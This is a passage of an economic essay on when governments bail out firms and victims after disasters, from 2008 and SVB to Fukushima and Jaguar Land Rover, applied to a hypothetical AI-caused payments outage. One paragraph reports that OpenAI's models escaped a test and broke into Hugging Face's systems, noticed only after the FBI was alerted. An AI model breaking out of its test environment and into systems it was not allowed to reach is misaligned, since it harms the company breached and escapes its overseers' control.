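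In September 2008 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took control of them, and the Treasury promised to cover any gap between their assets and liabilities, up to a limit. In return, the Treasury received preferred stock paying a 10% dividend, plus warrants to buy 79.9% of each firm's common stock for a nominal sum, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026). National Mortgage Professional's *GSEs Have Drawn $187.5 Billion From Treasury Department* (2012) reports the total the firms had drawn by October 2012. Some of that money went back to the Treasury, because the firms borrowed from it to pay its dividend when they could not afford to. Officials ended this in August 2012 by replacing the 10% dividend with all of the firms' profits above a small reserve, according to Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac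 in Conservatorship* (2016). By 2019 the firms had paid $301 billion in dividends, according to their regulator, FHFA (2023).

Holders of the firms' bonds and mortgage securities lost nothing. Shareholders lost almost everything, but their shares still trade. The Treasury valued its warrants at $78.6 billion in September 2025, which would make the remaining 20.1% of the common stock worth about $20 billion. The government still controls both firms, and the Treasury is still committed to providing them with up to $254.1 billion more.

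### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, a week after the takeover of Fannie and Freddie. Officials had looked for a buyer and then declined to lend. Lehman's shareholders lost everything, and its bondholders waited years for part of their money. On September 16, the Federal Reserve offered up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed mortgage securities for banks around the world, in exchange for 79.9% of the company. Government commitments to AIG later reached $182 billion. The banks that had bought its guarantees were paid in full, and its old shareholders kept a small stake. The Treasury eventually reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion.

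Federal Reserve officials later said they had no legal power to save Lehman because the bank lacked the collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this, and Lucas cites him as one of those who think the rescue should have gone further. After Lehman failed, a money market fund, which savers treat much like a bank account, could no longer repay its customers in full because it held $785 million of Lehman's debt. Savers began pulling money out of similar funds, and four days after the bankruptcy the Treasury announced a guarantee for the whole sector. Two weeks later Congress approved $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which spent most of its early money on bank shares. In the bank game's terms, the officials who refused to save Lehman found that *D*, the damage to bystanders, was larger than they had thought.

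### What the 2008 rescues cost

*Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas 2019) puts the cost of the American rescues in the 2008 financial crisis at $498 billion, or 3.5% of GDP. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac account for $311 billion of that and TARP for $90 billion. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated a similar cost for the two mortgage firms, $291 billion. President Obama, however, said in 2012 that the government had got back "every dime used to rescue the banks", and by September 2018 a running tally by the news organisation ProPublica showed a $97 billion profit on TARP, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

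ProPublica compared the cash the government paid out with the cash it got back. Lucas estimates how much the government gave away when it made each commitment, before anyone knew how the crisis would end. Suppose the government puts $100 billion into a failing firm, with an even chance of getting back $130 billion or $30 billion. On average it will get back $80 billion, an expected loss of $20 billion. The cost is higher than that because the bad outcome would probably come in a deep recession, when taxpayers can least afford it. If the government gets back $130 billion, ProPublica's method will show a $30 billion profit.

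Lucas's $498 billion figure is easy to misread as cash paid out. Bhardwaj, in *If the AI bubble does burst*, writes that American taxpayers "stumped up" that amount, and compares it with an official figure of £23 billion for the British bank rescue. A fair premium set before the crisis would have been much lower than Lucas's figure, because most years bring no crisis.

When the firms were rescued, their unsecured creditors gained most, and most shareholders were left with nothing. Lucas argues that shareholders had gained earlier, while the firms were healthy, because lenders who expected a rescue charged less interest. In a competitive market, customers would get that benefit through lower prices. A government can therefore leave shareholders with nothing in a rescue without taking back what they gained earlier from the lower interest rates.

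### Bank depositors above the insured limit

US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, about 94% of its deposits by value were uninsured, and its ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion. On Sunday morning, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said on television that the government would not bail out the bank's owners and investors. That evening, she and the regulators announced that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York would get all their money back. Shareholders and some bondholders got no protection, and senior managers lost their jobs.

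The law that lets regulators override the insurance limit requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to recover the cost from banks. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors had cost $16.3 billion. It charged about 114 banking groups 0.134% a year, for two years, on their uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A group with $25 billion of uninsured deposits paid about $27 million a year. By Lucas's test this was hardly a bailout, since taxpayers should lose nothing. However, surviving banks paid for the customers of failed ones, and the FDIC based the charge on deposits at the end of 2022, so no bank could reduce its bill by becoming safer.

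Customers of less important banks have done worse. When IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, failed in July 2008, about 10,000 customers had a total of roughly $1 billion above the insured limit, and the FDIC initially paid them half of it. In October 2024, nineteen months after protecting every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, the FDIC initially paid half of the roughly $7.1 million above the limit at the First National Bank of Lindsay in Oklahoma. Any further payment depended on how much the bank's assets sold for. The government in the ten-bank game also rescues banks that fail together but not a bank that fails alone.

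### The September 11 fund and the airlines

Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The same law set up a compensation fund for the injured and the families of the dead, and capped the airlines' liability at their insurance coverage, around $1.5 billion per plane. Nobody had promised these measures before the attacks. The liability cap protected the airlines' shareholders from claims that could have bankrupted the companies.

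The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who had died and to 2,680 injured people. Families who took the money gave up their right to sue the airlines, and 97% of those eligible accepted. The administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, based awards partly on lost earnings. As Congress had instructed, he then subtracted life insurance and pensions, so a well-insured family received less public money than a similar family without insurance.

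Officials were stricter with the loan guarantees. The board in charge approved only about $1.6 billion of the $10 billion and took fees and stock warrants in return. It guaranteed $900 million for US Airways, but in December 2002 it rejected a $1.8 billion request from United, which had lost two planes to the hijackers, because it found United's business plan unsound. United filed for bankruptcy within days and kept flying, but its shareholders eventually lost everything.

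Congress had created no comparable fund for the families of the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The 2001 attacks killed far more people and threatened an industry that the rest of the economy needed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recall that the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aviation. Congress created a federal terrorism insurance programme in 2002.

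### The pandemic

Insurers had largely excluded pandemics before COVID-19. American state regulators found in 2020 that 83% of business interruption policies excluded viruses or pandemics and that 98% paid only after physical damage. Most American courts sided with the insurers. The government still covered a good deal of the large loss that insurers had refused to cover.

Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program in March 2020. It offered small businesses loans of about two and a half months' payroll, which they did not have to repay if they spent enough of the money on wages and met other conditions. Autor, Cho, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, used payroll records to compare firms just below the programme's size limit with firms just above it. They estimate that:

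- 94% of small businesses received at least one loan, and the government will forgive almost all of the roughly $800 billion;
- the programme preserved 2 to 3 million job-years of employment, at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 each;
- only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and the rest went to owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers;
- about three-quarters of the benefit reached the richest fifth of households.

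They say the aid was poorly targeted because the United States had no system that could quickly identify which firms were in distress, so it paid nearly all of them. Other rich countries had better records and aimed their help more precisely.

Airlines got a separate programme, which paid out about $59 billion over three rounds. They had to keep their staff, suspend dividends and share buybacks, and limit executive pay. For large carriers, about 30% of the money was a loan and the rest was a grant. They also had to give the Treasury stock warrants. Airline shareholders kept their shares, unlike most shareholders of the firms rescued in 2008. Few people thought the airlines had helped cause the pandemic, so it was hard to argue for wiping out their shareholders.

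Some countries relied more on loan guarantees, whose cost is easier to hide. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas, 2024) finds that governments still underreport the costs and risks of such programmes.

### A power company with unlimited liability

Under Japan's nuclear liability law, the operator of a power station must pay for damage from an accident, with no upper limit and whether or not it was at fault. The operator must hold financial cover of ¥120 billion per site. Above that amount, the law allows the government to give whatever help it considers necessary. So officials had hinted at support before the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, but the amount was unknown.

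Claims soon far exceeded what the operator, TEPCO, could pay. The government refused to apply an exemption for exceptional natural disasters, so TEPCO remained liable. But the government also kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy. It set up a body that supplies the company with money for compensation, up to ¥5 trillion at first and ¥15.4 trillion by the end of 2023. In 2012 the state also bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO's shares, which gave it just over half the votes. Victims have received more than ¥10 trillion.

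TEPCO and the other nuclear operators are repaying the money over decades, partly through their customers' electricity bills, while the state pays the interest. At an interest rate of 1%, lending ¥10 trillion without interest is a subsidy of ¥100 billion a year, so by Lucas's test this was a bailout even if the operators repay everything. TEPCO's shares lost about 90% of their value but stayed listed. Its banks and bondholders lost nothing, although the government's chief spokesman had publicly suggested that the banks forgive some loans.

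The government had an unusual reason to protect TEPCO's bondholders. In a bankruptcy, they would have been paid before the evacuees, because Japanese utilities' bonds carried a legal claim on the company's assets that ranked ahead of ordinary debts, including compensation. Rescuing the company, along with its lenders, was therefore the easiest way to make sure the victims received their money. TEPCO owed the full amount because its liability was unlimited, but that did not settle who would supply the cash.

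### When the responsible company can pay

The explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed eleven people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Coast Guard directed the response, and a federal fund financed by a tax on oil advanced some of the money. The government then billed BP. Offshore operators had to pay for clean-up, but Congress had capped their liability for economic damage at $75 million, except in cases of gross negligence or broken safety rules. BP waived the cap and, after a meeting at the White House in June, agreed to put $20 billion into a claims fund.

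BP's costs eventually passed $65 billion. The company survived, but its shareholders went without three quarterly dividends, and at the worst point their shares had lost about half their value. Taxpayers bore some of the cost because BP could deduct about $15 billion of its $20.8 billion settlement with federal and state governments from its taxable income, which was worth up to $5 billion at the tax rate of the time. The owners could bear most of the loss because BP had made about $14 billion in profit the year before the spill and could sell oil fields to raise cash.

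A cyberattack in February 2024 was more like the payments outage. It disabled Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that handles payments between American medical providers and insurers, and many clinics could not collect what they had earned. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, advanced providers about $3.3 billion and had recovered more than 96% of it by June. UnitedHealth itself lent them more, over $9 billion, without interest.

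### Jaguar Land Rover's unused loan

In early September 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, for about a month. Small suppliers warned that they had at most a week's cash left, and JLR had reportedly not finalised a cyber insurance policy, according to IANS's *UK pledges 1.5 billion pounds loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*. No British government had promised to cover cyberattacks on carmakers.

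JLR asked the state's export credit agency to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion. The agency's chief executive judged the risk acceptable and the premium adequate in a letter (UK Export Finance, 2025). But the guarantee would have left the agency too exposed to a single company at an uncertain time for that company. It therefore fell outside the agency's normal criteria, and he needed a minister's written instruction to proceed. The business secretary gave that instruction the next day in *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)* (Kyle, 2025). The government announced the guarantee on September 28. Ministers normally give Parliament 14 sitting days' notice of such a commitment, but McDonald told members in *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability* (2025) that this one was too urgent.

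The banks making the loan bear £300 million of the risk, and the state bears the other £1.2 billion. Kyle (2025), in *Letter from the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee*, described the product as "neither a grant nor a subsidy" and the pricing as commercial. If he is right, the guarantee is not a bailout by Lucas's test. He justified it by citing the 34,000 people JLR employs in Britain and the 120,000 in its supply chain. He chose to support JLR rather than its suppliers directly because checking each supplier would have taken too long. According to a summary of a further letter in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), JLR alone decides whether to draw the money, and the government named no specific mechanism for getting help to smaller suppliers.

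By June 30, 2026, nine months after the announcement, JLR had drawn none of the loan, according to JLR (2026). The company had already arranged a £2 billion bridge loan on September 22, six days before the announcement, and it ended that month with £6.6 billion of cash and available credit. The attack cost it £196 million that quarter, on top of lost sales, according to JLR (2025). Public records don't show whether the unused guarantee reassured banks and suppliers, or whether the banks behind the bridge loan would have lent without it. If they would have, ministers took on £1.2 billion of risk for very little benefit.

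Other victims of computer failures got no such help. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, estimated that an April 2025 cyberattack would reduce its profit by about £300 million, and relied on its insurance and its own money. Governments also organized no general rescue for the companies hit by NotPetya in 2017 or the CrowdStrike outage in 2024. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Most of these companies were big enough to absorb the rest.

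### Losses left with the victims

Governments have left people who became sick or homeless to bear much of the loss themselves. Asbestos has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and claims have driven more than a hundred companies into bankruptcy. The trusts those companies left behind rarely have enough money to pay claims in full. RAND, a research organisation, found in 2010 that the median trust paid 25% of the value it assigned to a claim. In 2006 the Senate considered a $140 billion compensation fund that asbestos companies and their insurers would have financed. Supporters fell two votes short of the 60 they needed on a procedural motion, and Congress never created the fund.

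The California utility PG&E went bankrupt in January 2019, facing claims from wildfires that its equipment had started, including one that killed 85 people. Its settlement provided $13.5 billion for around 70,000 victims, half of it in PG&E shares. The victims have received about 70 cents for each dollar of approved claims, while PG&E's shareholders kept part of the company. The state did not make up the difference, although PG&E could not pay in full and the victims were plainly innocent. State lawmakers created a $21 billion fund in summer 2019, but it covered only later fires.

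### What makes a rescue more likely

Comparing people who received help with others in a similar position who did not gives some idea of what moved governments.

| Helped | Refused, or helped much less | Main differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIG and its creditors | Lehman Brothers and its creditors | AIG had more collateral, and officials had seen markets react to Lehman's failure |
| Uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank | Uninsured depositors at First National Bank of Lindsay | Officials feared runs on other banks in 2023 |
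| Families of September 11 victims | Families of Oklahoma City victims | More deaths, and lawsuits that threatened the airlines |
| Fukushima evacuees | Victims of PG&E's fires | Japanese law provided for state help, and bondholders ranked ahead of victims |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Marks & Spencer | A month without production threatened thousands of suppliers |

Each pair differs in several ways, so the table cannot isolate a single cause. But most of the rescues involved a threat that damage would spread to others. That threat also explains why governments protected people who attracted little sympathy, such as bondholders in 2008 and technology investors with millions in one bank account. Innocence alone was not enough to get asbestos victims a rescue. It seems to affect the form of help more than whether help is given. Congress gave grants to bereaved families and grounded airlines, while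 it let regulators take 79.9% of AIG.

A sudden disaster leaves officials no time to build an alternative to paying. The 2008 and 2023 bank rescues took a weekend or less, whereas people exposed to asbestos fell ill over decades, so Congress never had to decide on any particular day. A sudden disaster also gets more attention. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002 and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how much help victims need, so news coverage itself probably influences officials.

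A government rescue is less necessary when the company responsible can pay, as BP and UnitedHealth could. If the company cannot pay, the government may step in to help the victims, as in Japan, or leave them with what they can recover in bankruptcy court, as in California. The payments outage would cause sudden, visible damage that spreads, and the developer could not pay for all of it. It most resembles the cases in which governments paid.

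### The refusals nobody remembers

Fannie Mae, AIG and Silicon Valley Bank are famous partly because governments rescued them. When governments refuse, the firm usually spends several years in bankruptcy court, and few people outside the case hear about it. Lehman is an exception because of the panic that followed. Suppose 100 disasters leave large uninsured losses, and governments pay after ten of them. If people remember all ten rescues but only ten of the 90 refusals, they will think governments pay half the time, which is five times the true rate.

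Studies that start from a list of firms, instead of a list of rescues, avoid much of this problem. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) followed 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries from 1997 to 2002, along with similar companies that had no connections. Governments bailed out about 11% of the connected companies and 4% of the others. Most of those companies were never in serious trouble, so the figures do not show how often a failing firm gets help. They do suggest that bailouts depend partly on political connections, and not only on the damage a failure would cause.

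Some rescues also go unnoticed. Lucas counts a $60 billion bailout of the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer that had charged too little for its guarantees. It drew little attention because the losses passed through an existing programme with opaque accounts. The famous cases leave out rescues like this one, but they also leave out forgotten refusals, which probably matter more, so on balance they probably overstate how often governments pay.

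The evidence therefore supports the first premise for sudden failures that threaten many other people, and more strongly for creditors, depositors and customers than for owners. It does not show that governments pay for every large uninsured loss. Investors may still believe they do, because they remember the famous rescues, and a lender who wrongly expects a bailout will charge a risky company the same low interest rate as a lender who rightly expects one.

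## Whether governments would step in after an AI catastrophe

Past rescues suggest that governments pay after sudden disasters that spread to many other people, but no AI disaster has been large enough to test whether they would pay after one. In his 2025 article on insurance for frontier AI, Trout gives two conditions for a bailout. The catastrophe must be big enough to force an emergency response, and officials must consider the AI industry so critical to the economy or national security that they would prop it up. He thinks the first holds until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn of, and that the second looks increasingly likely to hold.

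Trout calls both conditions necessary, but the second matters only for rescuing the industry itself, including the developer's owners and lenders. A government can restore payment networks and compensate shopkeepers without caring whether the developer survives, so helping victims requires only the first condition. Trout counts that help as charity too, since the developer caused the costs and somebody else pays them.

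### An investment collapse and an accident

In public debate, an "AI bailout" usually means public money for companies that borrowed and spent too much. Companies could need one without any model malfunctioning, if customers paid less for AI than investors had hoped and developers could not afford the data centres they had ordered. The payments outage differs because the models damage other people's businesses.

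| | Investment collapse | Accident or attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong | Developers earn too little to cover their debts and contracts | AI agents, or people using them, do damage on a large scale |
| Who loses money first | Shareholders, lenders, cloud and chip companies | Households and businesses, many of which never dealt with the developer |
| Why a government might pay | To prevent a recession or a credit crisis | To help victims and keep essential services running |
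| What an expected rescue encourages | Too much borrowing and building | Too few safeguards, thin fallbacks, too little insurance |

A backstop for AI catastrophes would address only the right-hand column, so it would not help a lender whose data centre stands empty because demand was weak. But an accident can cause an investment collapse. If regulators switch off the developer's models after the payments outage, its revenue stops and it may default on its cloud contracts.

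### Whether the damage would be large enough

Trout's examples of a large enough disaster are AI-assisted chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, and AI agents that kill many people or make critical infrastructure fail. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has estimated what infrastructure failures might cost. In a 2023 scenario developed with Cambridge researchers, a cyberattack disrupts a major payments system, and the world loses $3.5 trillion of output over five years, averaged over three levels of severity. The United States accounts for $1.1 trillion of that loss. In a 2015 Lloyd's scenario, hackers cut power to 93 million Americans, which costs the country between $243 billion and $1 trillion.

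Lloyd's sells cyber insurance. Both scenarios assume that the attack succeeds, so although they show that a $100 billion payments outage would be modest for its kind, they don't show how likely one is.

Events in 2026 provide a little more evidence about likelihood. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. OpenAI reportedly noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that in August large technology companies warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks put hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet at risk. The Hugging Face breach shows that models can get out of a test and into a real company's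 systems, but not that they could hold a settlement network for nine days while its operators tried to remove them. The damage was also far too small to call for public money.

The size of the financial damage is also a poor predictor of when governments act. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused more damage than the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, but only the carmaker got government help, at a time when its suppliers were about to run out of cash. If the test is whether firms are about to run out of cash, the payments outage would easily meet it.

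Other AI disasters might not qualify even if they cost as much. Suppose a widely used model makes a subtle mistake in thousands of companies' pension calculations, and correcting it takes ten years and $100 billion. No network fails and no bank has to close over a weekend. The victims would be more like people with asbestos disease, who are still waiting for a national fund. Trout's first condition therefore holds for sudden AI disasters that interrupt essential services, but is doubtful for slow ones.

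### How much depends on the industry

The case for the second condition usually starts with the stock market. In March 2026, eight American technology companies, most of them heavily invested in AI, were worth $22 trillion, or 36% of the S&P 500 index of large American firms, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. At the peak of the dot-com boom, the eight largest made up 15%. About 60% of Americans own shares, compared with 10% at the 1929 crash.

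The AI industry increasingly relies on borrowed money. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that large technology firms had issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley expected AI companies worldwide to issue more than $500 billion in 2026. Separate legal entities hold some of the debt, so it does not appear on the technology firms' balance sheets. OpenAI has promised to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. If it cannot pay, its suppliers will lose revenue, and many of them have similar contracts with one another.

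Myers West is co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She cites an estimate that a $1 trillion drop in share values cuts consumer spending by about $35 billion. If the eight companies lost 5% of their value, or $1.1 trillion, after an accident, consumers would spend about $39 billion less by that estimate. No government would need to save a developer to avoid a drop of that size, which is a little over 0.1% of American GDP.

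She also cites an estimate that a burst AI bubble could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. At the same rate, spending would fall by $700 billion, or more than 2% of GDP, enough to cause a serious recession. But $20 trillion is nearly the whole value of the eight companies, so losing that much would require share prices to collapse far beyond the AI industry. One developer's accident might cause such a collapse if it convinced investors that nobody can deploy the technology safely, but probably not if they blamed it on one careless company.

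Even a recession would not force the government to rescue developers, since it could instead cut interest rates or send money to households. The Open Markets Institute argues for other remedies of this kind, and says that technology companies are not like banks, whose failures spread. Developers have no depositors who could all demand their money at once. Their lenders are a more serious worry. Pension funds and life insurers supply much of the money that private credit firms lend for data centres, and Myers West points out that outsiders cannot see how much banks have lent to those firms. In 2008 governments protected AIG largely because of what it owed to banks.

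There is less evidence that the government itself depends on the models. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists faster government adoption of AI among the ways the Trump administration has supported the industry, but adoption doesn't show that agencies would be unable to work without it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and with four suppliers it has little reason to save any one of them. Dependence will grow as agencies retire older systems and lose the staff who ran them, so Trout may be right that the second condition becomes easier to meet every year.

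The strategic argument for a bailout could also get stronger after an accident, although it would get weaker after an investment collapse. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, notes that the American government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because of its military value. He doubts that the same argument would save AI companies after an investment collapse, because voters would ask why such an important technology had missed its own revenue forecasts. Voters would not ask that about a model that had just stopped the country's payments for nine days. Officials would want to punish the developer, but also to keep its technology and engineers from going to a rival country.

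### What Friar, Altman and Sacks said

The clearest public statements on an AI rescue come from a few weeks in late 2025. On October 17, in an interview before an audience, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear power plants. Altman replied that once something gets big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort", and mentioned financial crises and insurers' mistakes as precedents. He thought the government would end up in that role for AI because of the economic impact he expected. He did not expect or want it to write insurance policies for AI companies. Cowen answered that a last-resort role is inevitable, but that he worried about the government becoming the insurer of first resort (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion,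 and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

The interview came out on November 5, the same day the Wall Street Journal published one with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, about how the company would pay for chips. The Blaze's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending* recounts what Friar said. She hoped for help from banks, private equity and perhaps government, and spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". A guarantee would make loans cheaper, she said, and let a company borrow more against each dollar of its owners' money. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." That night she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

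David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next morning that "there will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that the country had at least five frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. In the afternoon Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." He said the only loan guarantees it had discussed were for chip factories in the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*.

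In the same post, Altman wrote that he and Cowen had been talking about something going catastrophically wrong, such as an attacker using AI to coordinate a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not about saving a company that had built too many data centres. The transcript partly supports him, since Cowen asked about insuring a technology that people fear, as they fear nuclear power. But the precedents Altman chose in his answer were financial, and governments have saved companies in financial crises.

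Journalists soon treated the two remarks as one request. Gizmodo quoted both and wrote that an average listener might hear OpenAI's leaders asking the government not to let the company fail. But Friar was describing a guarantee for lenders, while Altman was predicting who would pay after a disaster. A guarantee can save the borrower money even if no lender ever claims on it. If it cuts the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 9% to 5%, for example, the borrower saves $400 million a year.

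OpenAI had given critics some grounds for suspicion. Ten days before his denial, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer manufacturers grants, loans or loan guarantees. In a letter to Sacks, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren read this as a request to prop up OpenAI's commercial data centres and asked whether officials had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI firm.

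Sacks's promise and Altman's prediction are compatible. Sacks ruled out saving AI companies that fail, and gave a reason that applies when one company fails by itself. He did not mention households and businesses harmed by AI. Altman predicted that the government would deal with a catastrophe, but did not say it should save the developer responsible. A shopkeeper who heard both men could therefore still expect compensation after a payments outage.

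The promise is also weak as a commitment. Sacks made it in a social media post, and by June 2026 he had left the job. A few weeks after making it, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "A reversal would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute takes this as a hint that the industry will want public money. Sacks may only have been arguing against regulation, but an official who believes that a fall in AI investment would cause a recession has a strong reason to prevent that fall.

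Altman's answer is the best direct evidence that the head of a frontier AI developer expects the government to bear catastrophic losses. But it was one unscripted reply at a live event, and it does not indicate that OpenAI takes less care because of that expectation.

### Replacing a failed developer

Sacks's argument that rivals would replace a failed developer has support outside government. Semafor's column *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* argues that the technology industry has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, and that OpenAI would disappear like many once-great start-ups if it could not support itself. Altman said much the same in his post.

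Whether rivals could take over depends on what caused the failure. Suppose five developers each serve a fifth of the market. If one goes bankrupt because it overspent, the other four each need to serve 25% more customers, and they can rent the failed company's data centres to do it. Similarly, Leicht argues that after an industry-wide crash, most of what investors have put into AI would be put to other uses, because data centres and engineers are easier to redeploy than a car factory.

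Suppose one developer's agents have disabled the payment networks, and investigators find the same flaw in two rivals' agents. If regulators suspend all three, the remaining two would each have to serve two and a half times as many customers. The spare data centres would still exist, but customers would have to move their work to unfamiliar models during an emergency. Officials might prefer to keep a suspended developer in business until it had fixed the flaw.

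Investors can also spread one developer's problems to the others. Leicht doubts that OpenAI could fail without bringing down the rest of the industry, because many companies depend on its contracts and much of the market's optimism depends on its success. This resembles the collective moral hazard that Farhi and Tirole describe, in which officials would let one bank fail but rescue ten that fail together. Having five developers makes a government less likely to rescue one that fails alone, but does little to prevent a rescue if all five fail together.

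However, keeping a model running does not require saving its owners. United Airlines kept flying throughout its bankruptcy, and its shareholders lost their entire investment. A court could let a developer go on serving hospitals and banks while creditors took over the company. This would be harder if engineers left when their shares became worthless, but the new owners could pay them to stay.

### Efforts to rule out a rescue

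In *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail*, the AI Now Institute asks Congress to say plainly, in advance, that there will be no federal bailout. Myers West told senators that a bailout was arguably already under way, citing a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor for Microsoft's data centres, federal land for new data centres, and officials who help AI companies sell abroad.

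These are subsidies to a growing industry. They are not bailouts by Lucas's definition, because no AI company's distress triggered them. But they suggest that the government considers AI important, which Trout's second condition requires.

The Open Markets Institute's objection to a rescue is more detailed. Its author, Matthew Scherer, finds that supporters of past bailouts argued both that the company was important, because it was too big or strategically valuable to lose, and that it was worthy, because it was financially sound or an innocent victim of outside events. He thinks AI companies would fail both tests after an investment collapse.

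Under his tests for an accident, the developer whose agents caused the payments outage could hardly claim to be innocent. A developer whose model hackers had stolen might argue with some justification that it was a victim too. Developers that had done nothing wrong but lost their customers in the panic would have the strongest claim. Congress gave cash to the whole airline industry in 2001, including carriers that had lost no planes. If AI developers receive a bailout after an accident, the rivals of the company responsible may benefit most.

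The no-bailout campaigns pay little attention to accidents. If Congress sent the message that AI Now wants, and investors believed it, developers' lenders would have more reason to scrutinize the companies they fund. But banks and shops could still expect relief after an outage, because nobody would have promised to refuse it. The campaigners might reasonably reply that they never wanted to deny relief to those businesses.

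Leicht thinks the controversy of November 2025 has already achieved some of what the campaigners want. He argues that OpenAI gained more from a vague impression that it was too big to fail, which reassured lenders and foreign governments, than it could expect from an actual bailout. Friar's remark led to public debate about a bailout, and the White House ruled one out. Politicians would also find a bailout hard to defend, because AI companies are unpopular and employ relatively few people, mostly in a state that presidential candidates do not compete for. Warren has continued to press the issue. In January 2026 she wrote to Altman, accusing OpenAI of repeatedly asking for taxpayer support while claiming to be financially stable (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

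Other politicians want the public to own part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the government half of them, and Trump has hinted that he likes the idea of public stakes, according to Fortune (2026). Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose a full takeover in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* if investors lose faith in the companies.

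A refusal to bail out an AI developer would be harder to believe if the government owned part of the company, because officials deciding on a liability cap would also be deciding how much the government's own investment should lose. In the $100 billion case, if the government owned half the developer, half of the $40 billion available to victims would come out of the public's stake. A liability cap of $10 billion would let the owners keep $30 billion, $15 billion of which would belong to the treasury.

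Some critics see the developers' safety warnings as part of the same pursuit of government favour. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that suited it. The same suspicion could also apply to bailouts. A company that compares its product to nuclear technology encourages governments to treat it as they treated nuclear power, including with a cap on liability in the United States. Anthropic's warning to investors in October 2026 that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe also implies that somebody else would have to cover it.

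There is evidence against this reading. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The warnings have also hurt the company. Sacks himself blames AI executives' talk of enormous risks for the popularity of Senator Sanders's bill, which would take half the company from its current owners. Even a sincere warning about a catastrophe can lead investors to expect that the government would pay for it.

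### Punishing the developer and paying its victims

Trout thinks that a public backlash and a bailout are to some extent mutually exclusive, so anyone who expects an AI accident to turn the country against the industry should expect less government help for it. He cites nuclear power as an example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, public hostility and tighter regulation hurt the American industry's profits and slowed its growth. After Fukushima, nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years.

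But Japan did both. While the reactors stood idle, the government kept TEPCO alive so that it could compensate the evacuees.

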